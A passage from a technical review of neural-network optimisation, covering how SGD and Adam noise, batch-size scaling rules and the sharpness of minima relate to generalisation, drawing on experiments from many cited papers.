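so a component of strength 4 grows about four times as fast as one of strength 1. SGD noise slowed the learning of each component but did not change the order. Without label noise, each component also ended at the same strength as under gradient flow.

The difference may depend on whether training repeats data. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues in which convolutional networks and transformers were trained on new examples at every step. Networks that switched from high noise to low noise reached the same solution as networks with low noise throughout. A network trained on each example only once has little chance to memorise it, so it may gain less from noise that discourages memorisation.

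### Adam and the fitting of noise

The penalty for SGD changes when Adam is used instead. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) derives that Adam's finite steps can penalise a slightly modified sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, but more typically they make that sum harder to reduce. The finite-step argument therefore gives no reason to expect Adam to favour regions with small gradients at typical settings.

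Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks*, propose a different reason why small batches help Adam. In their model, each image has two patches. One contains a feature that is the same in every image except for its sign, which gives the label. The other contains random noise specific to that image and a faint copy of the feature with the opposite sign. They prove results for a two-layer convolutional network trained long enough to classify every training image correctly.

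When each batch is a fixed fraction of the training set, the network's test error is close to 50% or worse, no better than guessing, but with enough batches per epoch it is close to zero. Both results hold with weight decay and for AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a decay term to the gradient.

The explanation depends on Adam's rescaling of gradients, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, whether its gradient is large or small. The feature affects one input coordinate, while an image's noise affects many, so with large batches the network's response to the noise grows faster than its response to the feature. With small batches, if an epoch has 100 updates, the feature contributes to all of them, but one image's noise contributes directly to only one. Before that image returns, its contribution to Adam's running averages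 has mostly faded, and weight decay has erased most of what the network learned from its noise.

Weight decay cannot fix large-batch training in this model because it has little effect until the network has already fitted the noise. It then only moves the network to a nearby minimum where the error remains.

This account differs from the penalty view at very small learning rates. The finite-step penalty disappears as η approaches zero, but small-batch Adam still behaves differently from full-batch Adam. Batch size can therefore affect Adam separately from the ratio η/B.

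Tang and colleagues also trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Adam and AdamW. With both optimisers, test error rose sharply beyond a certain batch size. They chose from only three learning rates, the highest being 0.0005, so poor tuning could account for some of the rise. Keskar's large-batch runs also used Adam, with ten batches per epoch, and lost at most about five points of accuracy, far less than the collapse in the theorem. Tang and colleagues note that some modern image networks do well with large batches, and suggest that network design and normalisation, which their model leaves out, may explain why.

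## How far learning rate can be traded for batch size

The rival views differ on the effect of increasing learning rate and batch size together. If only the ratio η/B matters, multiplying both by the same factor (the linear scaling rule) should leave training unchanged until the steps are too large for the SDE to approximate SGD well. In the stability view, the learning rate also has its own upper limit, which a larger batch can't remove.

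### Linear and square-root scaling

When B rises from 50 to 200, as in the earlier example, the linear rule raises η from 0.1 to 0.4, which keeps the drift and noise per epoch the same. The square-root rule raises η only to 0.2 and preserves only the noise per step. The linear rule can also be justified without the SDE. One step at B = 200 uses as many examples as four steps at B = 50. If the gradient barely changes over those four steps, one step with four times the learning rate moves the weights as far and adds as much noise.

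This argument holds only if the gradient stays nearly constant over the small steps, but the batch need not be large. In the appendix to their paper, Smith, Elsen and De point out that the noise in one step need not be Gaussian, as long as the total over many steps is. This explains why the rule works best with small batches, even though the central limit theorem applies least well to a single step when the batch is small.

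### Linear scaling on ImageNet

Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, tested the linear rule by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs at every batch size. They set η to 0.1 × B/256 and computed batch normalisation over groups of 32 images throughout.

At B = 8,192 the rule gives η = 3.2, which is too high for the first epochs, when the gradient changes quickly. Goyal's group therefore raised η gradually from 0.1 to 3.2 over the first five epochs, a technique called warmup. Accuracy was 76.26% with warmup and 75.16% without it, compared with 76.40% at B = 256. Holding η at 0.1 for five epochs and then jumping to 3.2 gave only 74.12%.

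The table shows how well the rule worked as the batch grew. The figures for the two largest batches come from *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which lists the results of Goyal's group beside its own.

| B | η after warmup | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 76.40% |
| 1,024 | 0.4 | 76.47% |
| 4,096 | 1.6 | 76.44% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | 76.26% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 | 75.21% |
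| 32,768 | 12.8 | 72.4% |
| 65,536 | 25.6 | 66.0% |

Accuracy stayed flat over a 32-fold range of batch sizes and then fell, and training diverged above 65,536. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw the same kind of breakdown on CIFAR-10.

Other learning rates did worse at B = 8,192. The square-root rule gave 73.78%, and leaving η at 0.1 gave 58.33%. Halving or doubling the linear rule's learning rate lowered the result by less than a point. All these runs lasted 90 epochs, so the ones with low learning rates also covered less SDE time. Hoffer's large-batch runs, which used the square-root rule, caught up only after many more epochs.

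Goyal and colleagues regard the loss of accuracy at batch sizes above 8,192 as a problem of optimisation rather than generalisation. Up to that size, the training curves matched the small-batch curve after the first epochs, while at 16,384 and above the training error was visibly different throughout. They also repeated the experiment with 6.8 million images, about five times as many, and accuracy began to fall at about the same batch size. The batch's share of the dataset, which was only 0.6% of ImageNet at 8,192 images, is therefore an unlikely cause, and the size of the steps is a more likely one.

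### Separate learning rates for each layer

The limit of about 8,000 does not apply to other networks. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (You, Gitman and Ginsburg, 2017) tested linear scaling with warmup on AlexNet. The small-batch run, at η = 0.02 and B = 512, reached 58.8% accuracy. At B = 4,096 the linear rule gives η = 0.16, but training already failed at 0.07, and the best accuracy at any learning rate was 53.1%.

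They traced the instability to differences between layers. After one step of training a version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, the length of a layer's weight vector divided by the length of its gradient was about 6 in the first convolutional layer and 1,345 in one of the fully connected layers. A learning rate that barely changes the second layer can overwhelm the first. Their method, LARS, therefore gives each layer its own rate:

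layer's rate = global rate × trust coefficient × (length of weights / length of gradient).

Leaving aside momentum and weight decay, LARS changes every layer by the same fraction of its weight norm at each step. With LARS, AlexNet reached 58.2% accuracy at a batch size of 8,192, compared with at most 44.8% without it. ResNet-50 reached 72.3% at a batch size of 32,768, compared with 73.0% at 256 with ordinary SGD. With more data augmentation, according to You, Zhang and colleagues, accuracy was 75.4% at 32,768 and 75.3% at 256, but fell to 73.2% at 65,536.

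LARS allows larger batches, but the linear rule still fails. For AlexNet with batch normalisation, the best global rate rose 11-fold, from 2 at B = 512 to 22 at B = 32,768, while the batch size grew 64-fold. Nado and colleagues later found that well-tuned standard optimisers could match LARS, so separate rates for each layer may not be necessary.

### When the SDE is accurate

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) gives the mathematical basis for using the SDE as a weak approximation to SGD, meaning that the two agree on averages over many runs, not on individual paths. Over a fixed span of SDE time, the average of any smooth quantity, such as the squared length of the gradient, differs between them by at most a constant times η. Nobody knows the constant for a real network, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether η = 0.1 is small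 enough.

The one-weight bowl gives a better idea of how small η must be. With curvature h and gradient noise of constant variance c, each step of SGD multiplies the variance of the weight by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²c/B. The variance settles at

ηc / (Bh(2 − ηh)),

while the SDE predicts ηc/(2Bh). SGD therefore has a larger spread, by a factor of 2/(2 − ηh). Under linear scaling the SDE's prediction stays the same as the batch grows, but the true spread does not:

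| Increase in η and B | ηh | True variance / SDE variance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| 8-fold | 0.8 | 1.67 |
| 16-fold | 1.6 | 5 |
| 20-fold | 2 | no limit |

The SDE is accurate in directions where ηh is small and useless where ηh approaches 2. It also requires the batch to be small compared with the dataset, because otherwise 1/B overstates the noise. Finally, the noise must have finite variance for the matrix C to exist.

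*Stochastic Modified Equations* also warns against assuming that the noise is constant. When the noise grows with distance from the minimum, the SDE can diverge even though its drift always points towards the minimum. In the one-weight model from the discussion of stability, where curvature has mean a and standard deviation s across examples, the SDE is dx = −ax dt + s√(η/B) x dW. The average of x² grows if s²/a exceeds 2B/η. For small ηa, this matches the stability limit found earlier, a + s²/(aB) ≤ 2/η, whose additional term a comes from finite steps. The SDE therefore includes the part of the limit that depends on η/B but omits the part that depends on η alone.

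### Testing the SDE on real networks

Simulating the SDE directly needs the full gradient and its covariance at every tiny step, which is too expensive for a real network. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a cheaper method, which they call SVAG. It divides the learning rate by a whole number l and combines the gradients of two independent batches with weights

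(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2.

The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to l, so the noise variance is l times as large. As a result, l small steps have the same total drift and noise as one step of SGD, and the process approaches the SDE as l grows. At l = 1 the second weight is zero, so the method is ordinary SGD.

Li's group trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs at two settings with the same ratio of learning rate to batch size. At η = 0.8 and B = 128, the accuracy curves for l up to 32 closely followed SGD's. At η = 6.4 and B = 1,024, they converged to a different curve from SGD's. They report that when the linear rule fails this way, SGD gets worse while the SDE still performs well, so the decline comes from the coarseness of SGD's steps.

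Smith, Dherin and colleagues found that taking several smaller steps on each batch lowered test accuracy, which seems to conflict with the match at B = 128. But this is weaker evidence against the ratio theory than it first appeared, because repeated steps on a batch have a different limit from the SDE of ordinary SGD and do not simulate it closely enough. In the one-weight model, the noise in a step of SGD raises the average of x² by a fraction η²s²/B, and so does the noise in the SDE over the same time. Many tiny steps on one batch multiply x by about exp(−ηa_B), where a_B is that batch's curvature, and the noise then raises the average by twice as much.

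Li and colleagues also derived a necessary condition for the SDE to work in networks with normalisation layers and weight decay. Making the weights of these networks longer does not change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Each gradient step therefore adds η² times the squared length of the batch gradient to the squared length of the weight vector, and weight decay shrinks the vector again. The squared length of the batch gradient is on average G + V, where G is the squared length of the full gradient and V is the total noise variance. The SDE includes only V, because the drift's contribution vanishes for infinitely small steps. SGD and the SDE can therefore agree only if V is large compared with G.

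The same reasoning limits the linear rule. If the weight length, gradient and noise may differ by at most a factor A between the two runs, multiplying η and B by κ must fail once

κ > A²(1 + V/G).

If A² = 2, the value Li's group used, and the noise is eight times as large as G at B = 128, the rule must fail above κ = 18, or B = 2,304. This formula predicted roughly where test error began to rise for three image networks, using measurements from a single small-batch run. It is therefore useful in practice, but the theorem does not cover test error, and Li's group chose A² = 2 because it worked well.

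### Heavy-tailed noise

Another challenge is to the assumption that gradient noise is Gaussian. In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, Simsekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) reported that the noise was far from Gaussian in every setting they tried, with extreme values so common that its variance would be infinite. Larger batches made little difference. They proposed replacing Brownian motion with a Lévy process, which can jump suddenly and so could carry the weights out of a basin in a single move.

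The evidence for heavy-tailed noise has not held up well. Li and colleagues proved that the measurement, which is meant for single numbers, can classify Gaussian vectors as heavy-tailed. This could happen if the coordinates have very different variances, because pooling them gives many small values and a few huge ones. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* argues that the variance is finite and the noise close to Gaussian. The variance must be finite for a fixed dataset and fixed weights, since there are only N gradients to choose from. It remains unclear whether extreme values are common enough to affect training.

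In one direct test, the noise in SGD greatly improved test accuracy, but its shape beyond the covariance made no meaningful difference. Li's group trained a network on CIFAR-10 with SGD at B = 125, and again with the full gradient plus Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Test accuracy was 89.4% with SGD and 89.3% with the Gaussian noise. With the full gradient and no noise, at the same learning rate, it was 75.5%.

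Heavy tails would not necessarily break the linear rule either. Suppose the noise follows a stable distribution with tail index α, where α = 2 is Gaussian and lower values mean heavier tails. Averaging B examples multiplies the noise by B^(1/α − 1), and adding up the 1/η steps in a unit of SDE time multiplies it by η^(−1/α). With the factor η from each step, the total is proportional to

(η/B)^(1 − 1/α).

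The ratio survives, although C and the formulas that use it do not.

### Why Adam needs a different rule

The square-root rule is wrong for SGD but well justified for Adam. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) explain the justification in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* using RMSprop, a simpler relative of Adam that divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If noise dominates, this root is close to the noise's standard deviation σ, which is proportional to 1/√B. After k steps with an average gradient g, the weight has moved by about kηg/σ, with a variance of kη².

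For a fixed number of epochs, the number of steps k is proportional to 1/B, so the variance kη² stays the same only if η grows as √B. The movement kηg/σ then also stays the same, because η and 1/σ each contribute a factor of √B. A larger batch increases Adam's effective step by reducing the noise σ it divides by, so the learning rate only has to grow as √B rather than B.

The full rule changes Adam's other settings too. When the batch size grows by a factor of κ, the rule also multiplies the difference between 1 and each averaging coefficient by κ, so that the averages cover the same number of examples. Going from B = 256 to B = 2,048 raises η from 0.001 to 0.0028 and lowers the usual coefficients of 0.9 and 0.999 to 0.2 and 0.992. Beyond a tenfold increase, the first coefficient would be negative, so this form of the rule cannot apply.

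Malladi and colleagues tested the rule between B = 256 and B = 8,192 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy changed by at most 3 points. On ImageNet and two language models, small and large batches differed by at most 1.5 points of accuracy and 0.5 of perplexity. These results are reasonable for a rule with no retuning, but 3 points is as large as several of the gaps that Keskar's group set out to explain. The derivation also requires the noise to be much larger than the gradient. Malladi and colleagues prove that no SDE approximation of this kind exists when the gradient is much larger than the noise.

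*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) objects that the square-root rule preserves the equation but changes the running average's starting value relative to the noise. That is correct, though the effect should fade as the starting value's weight in the average shrinks. A more general difficulty is that theory allows more than one scaling rule. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) derives a family of rules that preserve both the noise and the memory of past gradients, and only one end of the family agrees with the square-root rule.

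### From linear scaling to a constant learning rate

The SDE shows why the linear rule works but not what to do when it fails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, answered this with a noisy quadratic model, a bowl with many directions and constant gradient noise. In a direction with curvature h, noise variance c and initial loss ℓ₀, the expected loss after t steps is

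(1 − ηh)^(2t) ℓ₀ + [1 − (1 − ηh)^(2t)] × ηc / (2B(2 − ηh)).

The first term is what remains of the initial loss, and the second rises towards a floor due to noise. A higher learning rate removes the initial loss faster but raises the floor.

Suppose the aim is to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. When ηh is small in every direction, the floor is (η/4B) Tr(C), and it has to stay below the target. Let f be the floor as a fraction of the target, so that

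η = 4fB × target / Tr(C).

The number of steps is then proportional to 1/B times a quantity that depends on f and the starting loss but not on B. The best f is therefore the same at every batch size, so the best η is proportional to B, and doubling the batch size halves the number of steps.

The best learning rate grows in proportion to batch size until η approaches the stability limit of 2/h in the steepest direction. For example, take two directions with curvatures 100 and 1, C = H, a starting loss of 1 in the shallow direction and a target of 0.01. The best f is about 0.87, which gives η ≈ 0.00034B. The run takes about 9,600 steps at B = 1 and about 4,800 at B = 2. But η cannot exceed the stability limit of 0.02, where the shallow direction needs at least 114 steps even without noise. The linear rule would reach this limit at B ≈ 58, but in practice the best learning rate levels off gradually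 before then. The linear range and the plateau correspond to the noise-dominated and curvature-dominated regimes of Smith, Elsen and De.

Zhang's group found the same pattern in a small convolutional network on MNIST and an eight-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate for plain SGD rose linearly with batch size and then levelled off, while the best effective rate with momentum continued to rise.

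They also computed the best learning rate schedules for the model. These schedules started at the same high learning rate for every batch size, and only the final rate was proportional to B. This makes sense because noise matters little while the loss is far above the floor. It suggests that the linear rule applies mainly to the later part of training, at least where the only goal is a low training loss. The model draws new data at every step and has no test set, so it cannot represent any benefit that early noise may have for generalisation.

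### When the best rule depends on the direction

Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, looked for a scaling rule that works across tasks and did not find one. They used Muon, which makes the update to each weight matrix roughly equally strong in all directions, and AdamW for the remaining weights. After tuning at one batch size, they tried 216 scaling rules on a language model and 648 on an image network.

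On the image network, the best rule overall raised the learning rates with the square root of batch size. On the language model, the best rule overall kept the learning rates constant and increased weight decay in proportion to batch size, but the best rule also depended on how large the batches were. Starting from batches of 128,000 tokens, square-root scaling was best up to 512,000. Constant learning rates were best at one and two million, where they beat both the linear rule from an SDE and the square-root rule from a convergence bound.

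Dang's group explain this with the noisy quadratic model and a simplified optimiser that moves each weight by η according to the sign of its averaged gradient. When noise dominates, the sign is nearly random, and its average grows as √B. Keeping the average movement per example constant then requires η to grow as √B. When the gradient dominates, the sign is almost always right and a larger batch cannot improve it, so η must grow as B to make up for the smaller number of steps. The best exponent therefore depends on the starting and final batch sizes and on the ratio of squared curvature to noise variance, h²/c, which varies between directions, so no single learning rate is best for all directions.

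The argument applies to optimisers that normalise their updates, such as Adam and Muon, but not to plain SGD, whose average step is −η times the gradient however strong the noise is.

An experiment by Dang and colleagues on language-model training supports the idea that directions differ. They resumed training from checkpoints of a run with batches of 128,000 tokens, increasing the batch size to two million and the learning rate fourfold. This led to a higher loss than continuing with the small batch. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed 35% to 59.5% of the difference in loss over the next 134 million tokens. Keeping them in 768 random directions instead changed the difference by at most 3%. The benefit was absent late in training, after the learning rate had fallen, and the experiment measures only the short-term effect of a change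 in batch size.

When everything was retuned at each batch size, SOAP reached the lowest loss of five optimisers with batches of up to a million tokens, but Shampoo was best at two million. A comparison of optimisers at one batch size may therefore not hold at another, even with retuning.

### Where the ratio is enough

For SGD with fixed momentum, η/B is enough to predict loss and accuracy per epoch if the batch is a small part of the dataset, the noise is larger than the full gradient, and η is well below the stability limit. The largest batch meeting these conditions was about 500 for the wide ResNet of Smith, Elsen and De, below 1,024 for Li's ResNet on CIFAR-10, and about 8,000 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. This maximum also depends on η/B. If curvature caps the learning rate, halving η/B doubles the batch size at which η reaches the cap. For Adam, the ratio to hold fixed is η/√B, and this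 works only while noise dominates.

The edge-of-stability experiments showed that the ratio does not determine sharpness even within this range. The SDE is inaccurate in any direction where ηλ is close to 2, but it can describe the many flatter directions, where most of the loss reduction happens. Two runs with the same ratio can therefore have matching learning curves but end with different sharpness.

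## Whether flatness explains good generalisation

Runs with the same ratio η/B can reach the same accuracy but differ in sharpness, which the flat-minimum explanation does not easily account for. The ratio may affect sharpness and accuracy separately, so that they change together without either causing the other.

### Making a network sharper without changing its predictions

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed how to make a trained network as sharp as one likes without altering any of its outputs. Their argument relies on the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that many networks apply between layers. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. A two-layer network with weights θ₁ and θ₂ computes

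output = ReLU(xθ₁)θ₂.

If we multiply θ₁ by α and divide θ₂ by α, the two factors cancel, so the network produces the same output for every input and has the same test accuracy.

The rescaling does change the curvature. It multiplies the first layer's part of the Hessian by 1/α² and the second layer's part by α², and leaves the entries that mix the two layers unchanged. For example, with one weight in each layer and a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is ½(1 − θ₁θ₂)² for positive weights.

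| α | θ₁ | θ₂ | Output at x = 1 | Largest eigenvalue of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |

The sharpness has no upper limit, and neither does the trace, because at a minimum the trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. Dinh and colleagues also prove that rescaling a network with K layers can make many eigenvalues arbitrarily large at once. The rescaling divides the weights of every layer but the smallest by β and multiplies those of the smallest layer by β^(K−1).

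Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region where the error stays about the same. In a ReLU network this region extends along the endless curve of equivalent weights, so its volume is infinite at every minimum. Keskar's box sharpness fails because we can shrink the first layer until the box contains a network whose first layer is zero. That network gives the same output for every input, so the maximum loss in the box is at least that of the best constant guess.

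Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem with Keskar's measurements in random slices of weight space.

### Whether SGD finds such points

Rescaling a network's weights can change the sharpness of the minimum without changing the function the network computes, so accuracy stays the same. The raw sharpness of the final weights therefore cannot directly cause poor accuracy. But sharpness could still predict accuracy among the networks that SGD actually finds. Jastrzębski and colleagues defend this possibility by arguing that SGD does not tend towards the sharp points that rescaling creates.

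The stability limit supports them, because gradient descent with η = 0.1 would move away from the second and third points in the table. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) also finds that sharpness can be arbitrarily high when one layer's weights are small enough, but argues that training favours flatter solutions.

However, ordinary training can also change sharpness without changing the function. In the earlier two-weight example, a higher learning rate led to a flatter solution, but all the solutions made identical predictions.

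Depth has a similar effect. If a network multiplies its input by L weights in turn, one per layer, and their product must be 1, the lowest possible sharpness under the same loss is L. A ten-layer network of this kind is therefore at least five times as sharp as the flattest two-layer network that computes the same function.

### Measures that do not change under rescaling

One remedy is to measure changes in each weight relative to its size. Adaptive sharpness does this by multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the absolute values of the two corresponding weights. For every row of the table above, all four entries of the rescaled matrix equal 1, so its largest eigenvalue is 2.

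*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) instead combines the curvature of a chosen layer with the products of its weights. It considers rescaling whole layers, by multiplying one by a number and dividing another by it, and rescaling a single neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in the same way. The Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the weights with the gradients of the loss, and the Fisher sharpness that Ahmed and colleagues used are also designed to resist rescaling.

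These corrections are incomplete. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) warns that rescaling single neurons can still change some of the corrected measures. Dinh and colleagues object more broadly that we could describe the same network with entirely different parameters, and that almost any choice of parameters gives a different curvature. SGD runs in one particular set of parameters, so curvature there matters for training, but it still isn't a property of the function the network has learned.

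Batch sharpness, the quantity that governs the stability of SGD, may not explain generalisation either. Andreyev and Beneventano note that the connection between the two remains largely unexplored.

### Why confident networks look flat

Even with invariant measures, the log loss (cross-entropy) creates another problem. As in the earlier coin model, its curvature falls as predictions become more confident, even if the answers stay the same.

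The same happens in a deep network. If p is the predicted probability of the correct answer to one training example and f is the output that determines p, the curvature of the loss along one weight is

p(1 − p)(f′)² − (1 − p)f″.

Both terms contain 1 − p, which shrinks exponentially as training continues to raise f. Comparing networks after a fixed number of epochs therefore mixes the shape of the minimum with how far training has progressed. To separate the two, researchers need to compare networks at the same training loss.

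### Ranking thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a large test with this control. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, depth, width and optimiser. This gave 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and repeats and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000. They stopped each run when its cross-entropy reached about 0.01, and merged batch normalisation into the weights before measuring anything.

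They then tested whether more than 40 measures ranked the networks in the same order as the gap between training and test accuracy. Almost all the networks fitted over 99% of the training images, so ranking them by this gap is close to ranking them by test accuracy. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. To limit misleading correlations, they changed one setting at a time and averaged the scores. The last row of the table ranks the networks by the setting itself, assuming, for example, that smaller batches generalise better.

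| Measure | Batch size varies | Learning rate varies | Dropout varies | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.570 | 0.762 | 0.148 | 0.516 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.490 | 0.505 | −0.215 | 0.315 |
| Gradient variance at the end | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.119 | 0.292 |
| Remaining training loss | 0.440 | 0.140 | −0.402 | 0.147 |
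| Length of the weight vector | 0.236 | 0.174 | −0.516 | 0.052 |
| The setting itself | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.969 | – |

Worst-case sharpness did best overall and had a positive score for every setting. But when only batch size varied, sharpness predicted generalisation less well than batch size itself did. We would expect this if batch size affected sharpness and accuracy separately, although a noisy measurement of a true cause could also score lower. Small differences in the remaining training loss scored 0.440, so researchers must match the loss closely. The batch sizes were only 32, 64 and 128, so the experiment provides little evidence about the very large batches in Keskar's work.

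Jiang and colleagues tried to get closer to causation by testing how much a measure helps predict which of two networks generalises better when two of the training settings are already known. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. That was higher than the other measures they tested, but the remaining five settings still varied and could have affected both sharpness and generalisation.

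Results from medical images are similarly mixed. *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) found that flatness measures correlated best with generalisation overall, but many of the measures it tested failed completely for at least one pair of model groups.

### Where the correlation fails

Besides scaling learning rate and batch size together, *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* varied the learning rate at each batch size. Larger learning rates lowered the largest Hessian eigenvalue at every batch size, but sometimes no longer improved test accuracy when batches were large. Very high dropout also lowered the eigenvalue but made accuracy worse.

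Adaptive sharpness does not reliably predict generalisation in more modern settings. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship Between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested it on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on large pretrained image and language models after fine-tuning. Sharpness often correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In several cases, sharper networks had lower error on data from a different distribution than the training data.

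Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, give one reason why the evidence is so inconsistent. They combined sharpness with a measure of a network's complexity, such as the length of its weight vector. Among pairs in which one network was both flatter and simpler than the other, they counted how often the flatter, simpler network had the larger gap between test and training loss. All their sharpness measures were adaptive. Some used the local Hessian, and others used random changes to each weight, typically half its size.

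In networks without batch normalisation, the prediction was wrong in 49.5% of pairs for a ResNet-18 and 61.0% for a VGG-13 when it used the local Hessian trace. When it used the large changes, it was wrong in 3.4% and 3.0% of pairs. The worst-case measure that did best in Jiang's study also uses large changes, since it is based on how far the weights can move before training error reaches 10%.

These results support a version of the flat-minimum idea in which flatness is measured over changes of half a weight's size. Theories of SGD explain flatness only at a smaller scale, because the ratio η/B and the limit 2/η act on local curvature, and low local curvature may not extend to changes that large. Flatness at the larger scale was also an unreliable predictor of generalisation for a wide ResNet without batch normalisation, where about 40% of predictions were wrong.

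Cheng's group also measured complexity by the size of the network's outputs. Combining this measure with the local trace reduced the errors for the ResNet-18 to 4.1%, so the large changes were no longer essential. But larger outputs mean greater confidence, and a confident mistake adds more to the test loss. The measure may therefore be better at predicting the gap in loss than the gap in accuracy.

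### A test with Muon

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) tested whether flatness predicts generalisation for the optimiser Muon. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 16 epochs with versions of Muon, Adam and SGD. After an extensive search for good settings, they compared 64 runs for each optimiser.

With a constant learning rate, flatter solutions had a smaller gap between training and validation accuracy. The correlation between this gap and adaptive sharpness was between 0.45 and 0.69 for each optimiser, so sharpness accounted for 20% to 48% of the variation. The runs appear to differ only in their random seeds. If so, changes in η/B cannot explain the correlation. However, the runs did not all stop at the same training loss.

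The correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap disappeared when the learning rate fell during training. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep jittering, and a run that happens to stop at a bad moment may have both high sharpness and a large gap. Decay removes most of this jitter, which could explain the result.

Comparisons between optimisers also went against the flat-minimum hypothesis. At a constant learning rate, Muon's adaptive sharpness averaged 0.82, compared with 2.06 for SGD and 1.93 for Adam, but its gap was not correspondingly smaller. With a falling learning rate, Muon was the sharpest at 0.71, compared with 0.32 for SGD and 0.56 for Adam, yet its best version reached 94% validation accuracy, two points above the others. Čović and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds within each optimiser, but their results support this only for constant learning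 rates.

### Training for flatness directly

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to lower sharpness during training, so it tests the effect of flatness more directly than correlations do. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. SAM often improves test accuracy on images, and many researchers take this as evidence that flatness helps generalisation.

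A short calculation shows why the evidence is not decisive. If g is the gradient, the loss at the displaced point is approximately

L + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² × (curvature along g).

For small ρ, the largest term SAM adds to the loss depends on the gradient's length rather than the curvature. Penalising ‖g‖ pushes the weights in the same direction as the hidden penalty (η/4)‖g‖². SAM therefore changes training in more than one way, so its success does not show that lower sharpness caused the improvement.

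SAM can also reduce sharpness without improving accuracy. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* found that SAM lowered the largest eigenvalue at every batch size, but its accuracy benefit disappeared with larger batches.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that SAM can even make networks sharper by measures designed to be unaffected by rescaling. They argue that sharpness reflects the function a network has learned, and that a good function may need a sharp minimum. In their main experiments, they used ten random seeds. For each seed, they ran every training method for 100 epochs from the same initial weights, with the data in the same order. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. A higher value of either sharpness measure means a sharper minimum, even for the one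 called "relative flatness".

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Random crops and flips | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Random crops and flips + SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The most accurate network was more than 140 times as sharp as the baseline by either measure, but it also fit its training data less closely. A misclassified image has a log loss of at least 0.69, so the network's training error of 2.3% means its average training loss was at least 0.016. The baseline's was about 0.0001. This more than 150-fold difference in loss could account for most of the difference in sharpness.

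The runs that fitted all the training images make a better comparison. Weight decay nearly doubled both measures and left test accuracy unchanged. SAM with ρ = 0.0025 lowered relative flatness from 35 to 22 and raised accuracy to 73.3%. SAM with ρ = 0.05 raised relative flatness to 75 and accuracy to 79.4%. SAM therefore improved accuracy whether sharpness fell or rose. The training losses may still have differed, and the baseline's accuracy was low for a ResNet-18.

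Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained small networks to separate points on two circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the networks still classified all training and test points correctly, but their minima became sharper. The networks therefore generalised perfectly at different levels of sharpness. The tighter boundary may not be the only cause of the change in sharpness, because all the networks trained for 300 epochs and the narrower space between the classes may have left them less confident. In separate regression tasks, networks stopped at the same training loss still differed in sharpness, but they were learning different formulas, so we cannot use the comparison to predict which of two solutions to the same problem will generalise better.

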